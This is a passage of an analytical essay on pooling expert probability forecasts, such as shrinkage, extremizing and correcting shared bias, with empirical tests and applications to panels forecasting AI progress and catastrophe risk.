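In both versions, each expert answers 50% if the condition is one of their two and 30% if it isn't. When the condition is A, both experts answer 50%, but the event has a 40% chance in one version and is certain in the other. The experts give the same answers equally often in both versions, so we would need outcomes, not just a record of past forecasts, to tell the versions apart.

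Adding experts doesn't solve the problem. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) describes it as impossible "in a very strong sense" to combine many experts' forecasts of a single event with no knowledge of their evidence.

Neyman and Roughgarden's 34% guarantee for a plain average of five experts depends on their assumption of diminishing returns. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* that under weaker but still natural assumptions, no way of combining the forecasts can guarantee a better result than picking one expert at random. That result describes only the worst case. On real questions, averaging reliably reduces noise, which these models leave out.

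An analyst can learn more if the same experts make many forecasts and each expert is well calibrated. Guo, Li and Mu (2026) give a 90-day example in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*. One expert puts the chance of rain at 1/3 for the first 60 days and 2/3 for the last 30. Another says 2/3 for the first 30 days and 1/3 for the last 60. The first expert's calibration implies 20 rainy days in the last 30, and the second expert's implies 20 in the last 60. So it never rains in the middle 30 days, although both experts say 1/3. In most cases, calibration only narrows the range of possible answers. A panel that forecasts one catastrophe once gives the analyst no such record.

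### Asking the experts another question

Experts often know more than the analyst about each other's evidence, so recent work proposes asking them. When two forecasters both answer 2/3 in the earlier example of the two-headed coin, the right pooled forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different ones. The analyst could ask one forecaster what they expect the other to answer, on average.

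A forecaster who knows that both forecasters saw the same flip will predict that the other's forecast is 2/3. A forecaster who knows they saw different flips will reason that the other flip had a 5/6 chance of landing heads, which leads to a forecast of 2/3, and a 1/6 chance of landing tails, which leads to a forecast of 0. The expected forecast is then 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/9, or 56%. The analyst can tell from this one extra answer whether to extremize.

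Frongillo and colleagues apply the same idea to quantities that can take any value, such as economic growth, in a model where the true value is the sum of independent pieces of evidence. Suppose two experts both forecast growth 3 points above the baseline, and one of them expects the other's forecast to be 2 points above the baseline. Then 2 points of each forecast come from shared evidence and 1 point from private evidence, so the right pooled forecast is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points. It would be 3 if the expert had expected 3, because all the evidence would be shared, and 6 if the expert had expected 0, because none of it would be.

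In their model, an analyst can recover all the evidence by asking each expert one well-chosen question. For example, the analyst can ask the first expert for a forecast, the second how far off that forecast is likely to be, the third how much the first two answers together will miss, and so on. The sum of the answers counts every piece of evidence exactly once. If the analyst can ask only d questions to a panel of n experts, the most they can be guaranteed is d/n of the possible improvement over the baseline. For five experts, that is 20% with one question and 100% with five.

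The analyst doesn't need to know the baseline or the overlap, but the experts do. They need an accurate idea of what the others might know, and for the later questions they must also reason about several people's beliefs at once. Payments can encourage honest answers, much as the XPT's organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

Asking for reasons is probably easier for most experts. *Tell Me Why* (2025) models beliefs as separate pieces that may overlap between people. Experts answer one after another and see all the earlier answers. If they see only probabilities, they can't tell which pieces the earlier experts have already counted, but if they also see the reasons, they can add only what is new.

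The XPT collected participants' written reasons and their predictions of one another's answers. An analyst could use the reasons to check how many of the experts relied on the same arguments. The predictions are harder to use because they may reflect what people had heard in discussion as well as what they could infer from their own evidence.

The follow-up questions also assume that the experts share a baseline. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and expects a sceptical colleague to answer 0.1%. In these models, that gap would mean the two share almost no evidence, which is a reason to extremize strongly. But the colleague may have heard all of the worried expert's arguments and rejected them. For a panel of five, it would help to ask each expert which arguments they accept and which they have considered and found unconvincing.

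## Does shrinkage improve accuracy when it is tested?

Shrinkage lowers the total squared error in theory, and it did so in the baseball data, but the evidence from forecasts of events is weaker. In tests so far, it has slightly improved accuracy, slightly worsened it or made no difference. None of these tests closely resembled five people estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. The shrinkage target was the average of related questions, a market price, an average expert's weight or the previous day's forecast, depending on the test.

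### Shrinking toward related questions

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test. They had GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions that came out between May and July 2026. Some questions came from prediction markets, but most were about datasets such as economic statistics and share prices.

Shrinkage needs related questions, so the researchers had a second AI model write some for each original question. Nearly all the resulting clusters contain the original, its opposite, and a chain of stricter and looser versions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1, 3 or 5 points. About a quarter also contain a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. The average cluster has seven questions.

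The study ran GPT-5.1 ten times on every question to measure noise. It then shrank the first run's forecast toward its cluster mean with the positive-part James–Stein rule. The table compares this method with several alternatives.

| Treatment of the forecasts | Brier score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 0.1517 | |
| Shrink toward cluster mean, same noise for every question | 0.1503 | −0.9% |
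| Shrink toward cluster mean, separate noise for each question | 0.1492 | −1.6% |
| Shrink toward cluster mean in log-odds | 0.1552 | +2.3% |
| Shrink toward 0% | 0.1498 | −1.2% |
| Extremize from 50%, factor √3 | 0.1542 | +1.7% |
| Make each cluster logically consistent | 0.1474 | −2.8% |
| Average ten runs | 0.1417 | −6.6% |

*Lower is better.*

The gains from shrinkage are small, and Yuan and colleagues do not test whether they could be due to chance. Shrinking every forecast toward 0% by the same proportion, which ignores the clusters, did about as well, so the related questions probably added little useful information.

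The way the clusters were built explains much of this. The probabilities of a question and its opposite add up to 100%, so their mean is 50% whatever the evidence. The chains have a similar problem, because we know before seeing any forecast that a win by 1 point or more is at least as likely as a win by 5 or more. These questions are not exchangeable, and their mean is a poor target for shrinking any of them.

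Suppose the forecasts are 50% that a candidate wins, 30% that they win by at least 1 point, 20% by 3, 10% by 5, 5% by 7 and 2% by 10. The opposite question, whether the candidate fails to win by at least 5 points, gets 90%. The mean of all seven forecasts is 29.6%, which is a poor guide to the chance of a 5-point win. Including the opposite question also widens the spread of the forecasts, and the James–Stein rule shrinks less when the spread is wide. With GPT-5.1's typical noise, the rule gives the mean a weight of only 7%, which moves the 10% forecast to 11.5%. Without the opposite question, the weight would be 20%.

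There was also little noise to remove. Averaging ten runs eliminates nine-tenths of the variance between runs, and it lowered the Brier score by 0.010. The full variance is therefore about 0.011 (a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points), which is only 7% of the original score of 0.152. The rest of the score comes from errors that GPT-5.1 repeats in every run and from the unpredictability of the events. People differ from one another far more than runs of one model do, so shrinkage would have more noise to remove in a panel of five humans.

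The poor result in log-odds may come from very confident forecasts, because small changes between runs become large on that scale when a forecast is near 0% or 100%. The test assumed the same noise for every question in a cluster, so one such forecast could make the rule shrink all the others too much. An analyst working in log-odds with a human panel could have the same problem if the panel includes answers like 0.001%.

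The extremizing result is consistent with the gains on Metaculus, where the analyst extremized a pooled forecast from dozens of people. Here the researchers extremized a single forecast, which Neyman and Roughgarden's formula would leave unchanged.

Two of the other methods made better use of the clusters. The simpler one changes the forecasts by the smallest amount that makes them obey the laws of probability. If a model gives 40% for a win by at least 1 point and 50% for a win by at least 5, both become 45%. This improved the Brier score more than any version of shrinkage did.

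The researchers' own method did best. It used a small language model trained to read the reasons behind all the forecasts in a cluster and then revise the forecasts, which improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasons, the improvement fell to 2.7%. When the model read reasons from ten runs of the same question and saw no related questions, the improvement was 8.9%, and the difference from 9.3% is well within chance. In this test, reasons helped much more than related questions, which is a good argument for collecting written reasons from a small human panel, although people's reasons may be less complete than a model's.

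### Shrinking toward a market price or base rate

A better target might be an outside forecast of the same question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes an AI system that researches each question five times independently and averages the five forecasts in log-odds. In the full version of its shrinkage rule, the target is the market price for questions from prediction markets, the historical base rate for questions about datasets, and 50% where neither is available. The weight on the system's own average is

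α = 5τ²/(5τ² + σ²)

This is 1−B for a panel of five, with σ² estimated separately for each question from the spread of its five forecasts.

The system's developer also tested a simpler rule:

α = the larger of f and 1 − c·s

Here s is the standard deviation of the five forecasts in log-odds, c sets how quickly shrinkage increases with disagreement, and f is a minimum weight for the system's own average. With c = 0.3, f = 0.5 and s = 1, α is 0.7, so shrinking an average of 80% toward 50% gives 73%.

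The developer chose c and f by cross-validation on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, with 791 outcomes. For each question, the developer found the values that worked best on all the other questions and applied them to the one left out. The best setting was f = 1 (no shrinkage), whether or not the system received market prices and base rates as inputs, so shrinkage produced no measured gain on this benchmark.

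This has two plausible explanations that would not apply to a human panel. When the system received a market price, its forecast already took the price into account, so shrinking toward the price would count it twice. Without market prices or base rates, the only target to shrink toward was 50%, which contains no information about the question.

The market price was a strong target by itself. Used as the forecast on the market questions, it had a Brier score of about 0.034, compared with 0.026 for the full system, and the difference could be due to chance. No forecast of AI catastrophe has a comparable track record, so a panel on AI risk would have to shrink toward a target whose accuracy nobody has checked.

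Another problem is that disagreement among the five runs sometimes reflected evidence, not noise. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The five runs averaged 57%, but one gave 28% based on the site's use of static map images, which staff have to edit by hand. The name did not appear in time. Shrinking the average toward 50% would have helped very little, far less than giving more weight to the 28% forecast.

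### Shrinking the weights of human experts

Shrinkage can also apply to the weight each expert gets. In Cooke's *classical model*, a widely used method for combining expert judgments, experts first answer *seed questions* whose answers the analyst already knows. Each expert's weight is proportional to a calibration score multiplied by a score for how narrow their ranges are. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly on the seed questions. Experts with very poor calibration can get no weight.

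With only ten or so seed questions, much of the difference between experts' weights may be luck. *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation* (Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues, 2023) therefore shrinks each weight toward an average weight, and shrinks it further if that expert's weight varied a lot between samples of questions. The basic James–Stein rule, which shrinks toward zero, would have changed nothing, because it multiplies every weight by the same number and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 cancels this out.

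The researchers had data from 51 professional studies, but only two had enough seed questions for a proper test. In each, they calculated weights from the first ten questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest.

Dharmarathne and colleagues tested shrinkage in two studies and call the results inconclusive. In one study, it raised the panel's calibration score from 0.750 to 0.759 and its information score from 1.04 to 1.08. In the other, it raised the information score from 0.24 to 0.28 but cut the calibration score from 0.015 to 0.004. The tests may have slightly favoured shrinkage, because they used the same questions to estimate how much each weight varied and then to score the panel.

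They also applied the method to 49 studies, but used the same seed questions for both the weights and the scores, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on new questions. The panels in these studies are much closer in size to those on AI risk. Five of them, on subjects such as volcanic hazards and melting ice sheets, had between 8 and 20 experts.

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) had more success with a different rule in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*. The rule reduces the weight of anyone whose current forecast is far from the group's average and pulls all the weights toward values based on past accuracy. It beat the benchmark methods on forecasts of Walmart's sales and on a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters.

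Both applications involved repeated forecasts of the same kind of quantity, so the analysts could learn whose errors were small and how much to rely on past accuracy. An AI risk panel could use the XPT's 38 resolved questions as seed questions, but accuracy on them may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. Giving less weight to outliers is also risky when one person may know something the others don't, as in the WorldAtlas example.

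### Shrinking toward yesterday's forecast

The largest test with human forecasters, *Probability aggregation in time-series*, used data from the tournament run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The data cover 2,365 forecasters and 166 political and economic events between 2011 and 2013. Because most people forecast a question only once or twice, each question received an average of about 13 forecasts a day from a changing set of people.

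The model assumes that each question has a hidden "crowd belief", a log-odds value that drifts from day to day. It sorts forecasters into five groups by how expert they consider themselves on the question. Each group has a bias factor that is the same for every question. With a factor of 0.5, the group's forecasts are on average half as far from 50% in log-odds as they should be, so its members say 73% when the best forecast is 88%. The model treats all other variation in the forecasts as random noise.

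Each day's estimate is a weighted average of the new forecasts and the estimate carried over from the day before. This is shrinkage with yesterday's belief as the target, and the weight on the target has the same form as B:

(σ²/n) / (σ²/n + P)

P is the variance of the carried-over estimate. It plays the role of τ² and is larger for questions whose crowd belief changes quickly.

The researchers' estimates for two questions show how much the weight can vary. Belief changed quickly on whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify an expanded bailout fund, with a daily variance of 0.27. The daily variance was 0.04 for a question about the level of Japan's Nikkei share index. On a day with five new forecasts, yesterday's estimate would get a weight of about 48% for the bailout question and 72% for the Nikkei question, ignoring the bias factors and any steady trend.

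It is impossible to tell from the forecasts alone whether a crowd is too cautious or the events really are uncertain. The researchers therefore chose the overall scale of the crowd beliefs that gave the best scores on resolved questions. This step is extremizing with a factor learned from outcomes. They tested the model by cross-validation, leaving out about a tenth of the questions at a time.

| Pooling rule | Brier score, averaged over days | Brier score, averaged over questions |
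|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.096 | 0.082 |
| Without bias factors or rescaling | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Moving average in log-odds, with fitted group factors | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| Moving average of probabilities | 0.111 | 0.102 |

*Lower is better.*

The full model was well calibrated on the held-out questions. Without the bias factors and rescaling, its forecasts were much too cautious. A version that estimated the scale and the crowd beliefs in one Bayesian calculation was overconfident on new questions. It did slightly better than the others on questions lasting 30 days or less, where there was little uncertainty.

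All five groups were too cautious on average, and the self-described top experts were the least cautious. If that also holds for AI, a panel of specialists needs less extremizing than a panel of generalists. But these are group averages, and individual members could still be overconfident.

These results support combining forecasts over time and correcting for caution, but they are not evidence for shrinkage toward related questions. The questions share only the bias factors and the scale, and each has its own drift and noise. The model never moves the estimate for one event toward the estimates for others. The panels were also large, with at least 212 forecasters per question over its lifetime.

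### A test on panels of two to ten people

None of these studies tested shrinkage toward related questions on human panels of two to ten people drawn from a larger group. The closest is the test of Satopää's method for one-off questions, which shrinks toward a baseline rather than toward the answers to related questions. In groups of five, it did no better than a probit average.

The tournament data could support a direct test:

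1. Sort the questions into related sets by topic and deadline, without looking at the forecasts.
2. For each question, draw a small panel at random from the people who answered it. Let the size vary between 2 and 30 within each set, as it does in real surveys about AI.
3. Apply every rule to the same small panels: the average in log-odds, the median, a sample threshold with a fallback, shrinkage toward the set's mean, a hierarchical model, and an extremized average. Estimate σ² and τ² only from the small panels, because a real analyst would have nothing else.
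4. Compare each result with the average of everyone who was not drawn, and separately with what happened.
5. Repeat the draws about a thousand times. Choose any adjustable settings on half of the related sets and report results for the other half.

A few dozen questions might be enough to find which rule best recovers the group's opinion, using the comparison with everyone else. Comparing the rules with outcomes is much harder, because drawing experts repeatedly removes the luck in who was chosen but not the luck in how events turned out.

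Suppose the true probability of an event is p, and a better rule moves the forecast from p + δ to p. The Brier score improves by δ² on average, but the improvement on a single question has a standard deviation of 2δ√(p(1−p)). An 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the 5% significance level requires about 31·p(1−p)/δ² independent questions.

| Forecast moves from | To the true probability | Questions needed |
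|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 165 |
| 40% | 30% | 660 |
| 35% | 30% | 2,600 |
| 2% | 1% | 3,100 |

The 166 tournament questions could therefore reveal only very large differences between rules, even if all the questions were used. Testing the rules on the rare events that matter most for AI risk would take thousands of questions, of which only about 1% would resolve positively.

Random draws also make the test too easy, since real small panels are rarely random samples. An analyst could draw some panels only from self-rated experts, or use the first five people to answer. About 10% of the tournament's forecasts came from people who chose one of the top two levels of expertise, which would leave roughly 70 people to draw from on a typical question with about 700 forecasters. If shrinkage worked for random panels but not for these, the likely cause would be bias in who answers.

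Only the comparison with outcomes requires resolved questions, so LEAP's organisers could run the other one now on their questions about AI catastrophe.

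## Which errors remain however the answers are combined?

Combining forecasts reduces errors that differ from one expert to the next, but it can't remove a *shared error*, a mistake that most of the panel makes in the same direction, because the average contains that mistake too.

### Shared error and individual noise

Let t be the log-odds of the best forecast anyone could make on the available evidence, and suppose expert i answers t + b + eᵢ. Here b is the shared error, and eᵢ is individual noise with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of n answers is

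b² + σ²/n

Adding experts reduces the second term but not the first. The table again uses σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, with a shared error of 1.5, which makes every expert's odds wrong by a factor of 4.5.

| Experts | Shared part | Noise | Total | Total after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 4.25 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 3.05 | 2.69 |
| 30 | 2.25 | 0.13 | 2.38 | 2.37 |
| unlimited | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

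*Expected squared error in log-odds. The last column assumes that the experts make the same shared error on the related questions.*

With five experts, shrinkage removes 44% of the noise but only 12% of the total error. It does not remove b, because the target also contains b. If m is the correct target, the estimate is (1−B)(t + b) + B(m + b), which equals (1−B)t + Bm + b.

Suppose the best forecast is 10% for one question and 5% for a typical related question, but experts' odds are 4.5 times too low on all of them. Ignoring noise, the experts answer 2.4% on the first question and 1.2% on the typical related one, which is the shrinkage target. Shrinkage with B = 0.44 then gives 1.7%. It would have given 7.4% without the shared error, so the odds are still 4.5 times too low.

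Extremizing makes a shared error larger. If the baseline is correct, a factor of 1.53 turns an error of 1.5 into one of 2.3. A hierarchical model doesn't correct the error either, because lowering every answer by 1.5 lowers its estimate of μ by about 1.5 and leaves the intervals as narrow as before.

### Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low

In 2022, superforecasters in the XPT gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found similar misses on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Across all four questions, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%.

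These averages look worse than they are. If they are the probabilities given to progress at least as fast as what occurred, a well-calibrated group would average 50%, not 100%, because the actual result sets the threshold. Still, on four independent questions, such a group would average 24.6% or less only about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time. The four questions were not independent, since they all depended on how fast language models improved, so the result is closer to one large surprise than to four.

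The two groups erred in the same direction, so shrinking one toward the other would not have helped. With B = 0.44, shrinking the experts' 8.6% toward the superforecasters' 2.3% gives about 5%, which is further from what happened. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy on the 38 resolved questions by about one standard deviation, but there was no good evidence that the median beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

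Later forecasts of AI have often been too low as well. In late 2025, LEAP's experts forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader of that post pointed out that the set had only fifteen problems, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve five.

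In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030 that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Some of the low forecasts reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award, rather than doubts about AI.

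Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a LEAP panelist, also scored his own forecasts. He had expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Todd chose which forecasts to include, so his review is less systematic than the XPT's.

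Todd's explanation shows how forecasters can come to share an error. AI had improved faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Other forecasters looking at the same charts could easily have made the same choice, and asking more of them would not have changed the average much.

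Not every group's forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and posts on X about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
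| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most benchmarks, but far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the results don't favour either view.

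The direction of the error therefore depends on the question. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. XPT participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment so far.

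### Correcting for bias with resolved questions

If a group's forecasts have been consistently too low, an analyst could measure by how much and adjust its other forecasts. Suppose experts gave a 20% chance to each of twenty AI milestones with deadlines fixed in advance, and eight were reached in time. The log-odds of 40% are 0.98 higher than those of 20%, so the group's estimated bias is −0.98 in log-odds. Adding 0.98 to the log-odds of the group's 3% forecast for an AI catastrophe raises that forecast to 7.6%.

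Even if the twenty outcomes were independent, the 95% interval for the correction would run from about 0.1 to 1.9, so the 3% could become anything from 3.3% to 17%. Milestones that depend on the same trend provide less information, so the true interval is wider. The method also fails if every milestone happened, because the best-fitting correction is then infinite. In that case the analyst has to shrink it with a prior.

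The larger problem is the assumption that the group makes the same error, in log-odds, about catastrophes as about milestones. If only 30% of the error carries over, the corrected forecast is 4.0%. If the error on catastrophes is half as large and in the opposite direction, the corrected forecast is 1.9%.

The error may not carry over, because forecasters have erred in different directions even on closely related questions, such as benchmark scores and computing power. A catastrophe also depends on what people do with AI, how well safeguards work and how governments respond, so a group could underestimate AI's abilities and still overestimate the harm AI will cause.

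The error also changes over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts of benchmark scores that Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact more than experts had over nine months. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median. A correction fitted to superforecasters' 2022 answers could therefore easily overshoot now.

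That survey's near-term forecasts may still have been too low. Experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Resolved questions have also not shown which views on catastrophe to trust. In the XPT, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and forecasts of long-term risk were all close to zero. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, notes that experts and superforecasters often gave similar short-run forecasts, so learning what happens by 2030 can't settle their disagreement about 2100.

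The adversarial collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters looked for short-run questions that would separate them. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says the best question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between the camps. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already named slow feedback and the lack of good proxies for long-run outcomes as obstacles in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022).

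A more defensible correction changes only the forecast of AI progress and keeps the experts' view of what that progress would lead to. LEAP's median expert put a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% with slow AI progress, 5% with rapid progress and 2% overall. If these were the only two scenarios, the 2% would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. Doubling that chance to 50% would raise the overall forecast to 3%. Adding 0.98 to the log-odds of the original 2% forecast would raise it to 5.2%, which is higher than the experts' forecast for rapid progress. This correction still relies on the experts' 1% and 5%, which nobody can check.

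### Wording and anchors

The public survey connected with the XPT shows how large an error from wording can be. Respondents first put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 2%. When the researchers then showed them the probabilities of other events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for a "1 in X" answer, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

The two medians differ by a factor of 600,000, or 13.3 in log-odds. A larger sample would have made each median more precise without bringing them closer together. The second version changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which change mattered more. When the researchers removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was tiny.

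Percentages can mislead in the other direction. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that the "1 in X" format can mislead too, since some people think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. It suggests giving the same figure in several formats.

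As of 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. An employee commenting on the institute's announcement of the XPT expected a smaller effect in these groups, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a factor one thousandth as large as the public's would still be 600.

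Very low answers have a further problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A stands for "the argument is sound", the probability of an event X is

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

Suppose an argument implies a risk of one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, 10,000 times the original figure. Someone who puts the risk of AI extinction at 1 in 30 million therefore needs an extremely reliable argument, and if a whole panel relies on the same argument, any flaw in it affects all their answers.

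The XPT's organisers also gave participants background material that listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of them 5%. Suppose everyone moves halfway, in log-odds, from their own view toward 5%. A panel that would have averaged 1% then averages 2.3%, however many people it has. The spread of answers also halves, so the panel appears to agree more closely. A shrinkage formula that estimates σ² from those answers would then move the average less toward the target, even though the anchoring has made the average less trustworthy.

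Outdated information can also anchor forecasts. Epoch AI's respondents saw a combined revenue figure of $4.7 billion for the AI companies, although the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, well below the actual $30.4 billion, so the old figure explains only part of the underestimate.

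### Who agrees to answer

People who agree to forecast AI risk probably differ from those who don't. Suppose half of all AI researchers would say 5% and half 0.25%, and the more worried half are twice as likely to respond. Averaging in log-odds would give 1.1% for all researchers but 1.9% for those who respond. With ten times as many invitations, the average would still be 1.9%.

Analysts can correct for differences they have measured, as LEAP's organisers did for ties to effective altruism, but not easily for traits they never recorded, such as openness to unusual arguments. A commenter on the XPT announcement suggested inviting academics from unrelated fields who are as busy as the experts, to see whether those who agreed to join also gave high forecasts.

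Familiarity with AI safety is probably one of the traits that matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. A panel of well-read volunteers misrepresents AI researchers as a whole, but it could forecast better if its members know arguments that the others have not considered. If people study AI safety because they were already worried, their knowledge is weaker evidence that they are right.

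### Does a single probability hide too much?

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a probability mixes randomness with ignorance. He gives the example of a die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Based on the visible sides, 1/3 is a reasonable probability of rolling a star. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, which gives a *Belief* of 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, because only two are known to be blank, which gives a *Plausibility* of 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures our ignorance.

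Lohn proposes describing each expert's view of AI risk by three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). An expert who says 25% might mean (C, N, I) = (0.25, 0.75, 0) or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second, and a policymaker might well react differently to the two.

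This also separates reasons for disagreement. A sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could both have a Belief of 0.05%. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and how much is unknown.

Combining the three numbers across experts raises familiar problems. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each assigns the rest to ignorance, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If each instead assigns the rest to no catastrophe, their views partly conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales what is left, giving 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

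Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If five experts are each 20% certain of a catastrophe and otherwise ignorant, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. That would be far too high if all five had relied on the same report. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is closer to an average. Any mistake in the shared evidence would remain.

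The strongest case for keeping a probability is that decisions require one. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of a $1 trillion accident by a tenth. It is worth the cost if the probability of the accident is above 1%. A Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% don't show whether it is, but the government must still adopt or reject the measure, and either choice treats the probability as above or below 1%. Converting belief, disbelief and ignorance (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) into a probability requires a rule for handling the ignorance. Lohn's formula gives 25%, while splitting the ignorance evenly gives 49.9%.

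Lohn accepts that the proposed measures can give paradoxical results, and recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but add two questions, one about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and one about the strength of the evidence against it. These questions take little effort, and the answers could show whether a panel's 3% estimate comes from evidence of safety or from having almost no evidence.

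Vague categories are a poor alternative to numbers. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's summary of research led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, accuracy fell when analysts put numerical forecasts into broader bins. It fell for forecasters at every skill level, and the best forecasters lost the most. The forecasts were about geopolitics, so this doesn't show that anyone can tell a 3% risk of AI catastrophe from a 4% one.

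An analyst can also report a probability with a range that allows for shared error. Suppose five experts average 3%, with σ² = 4. The 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 15% if it allows only for noise. If the analyst thinks the shared error has a standard deviation of 1.5 and could go in either direction, the interval widens to 0.1% to 49%. The 1.5 has to come from track records or judgement, because it can't be estimated from the five answers.
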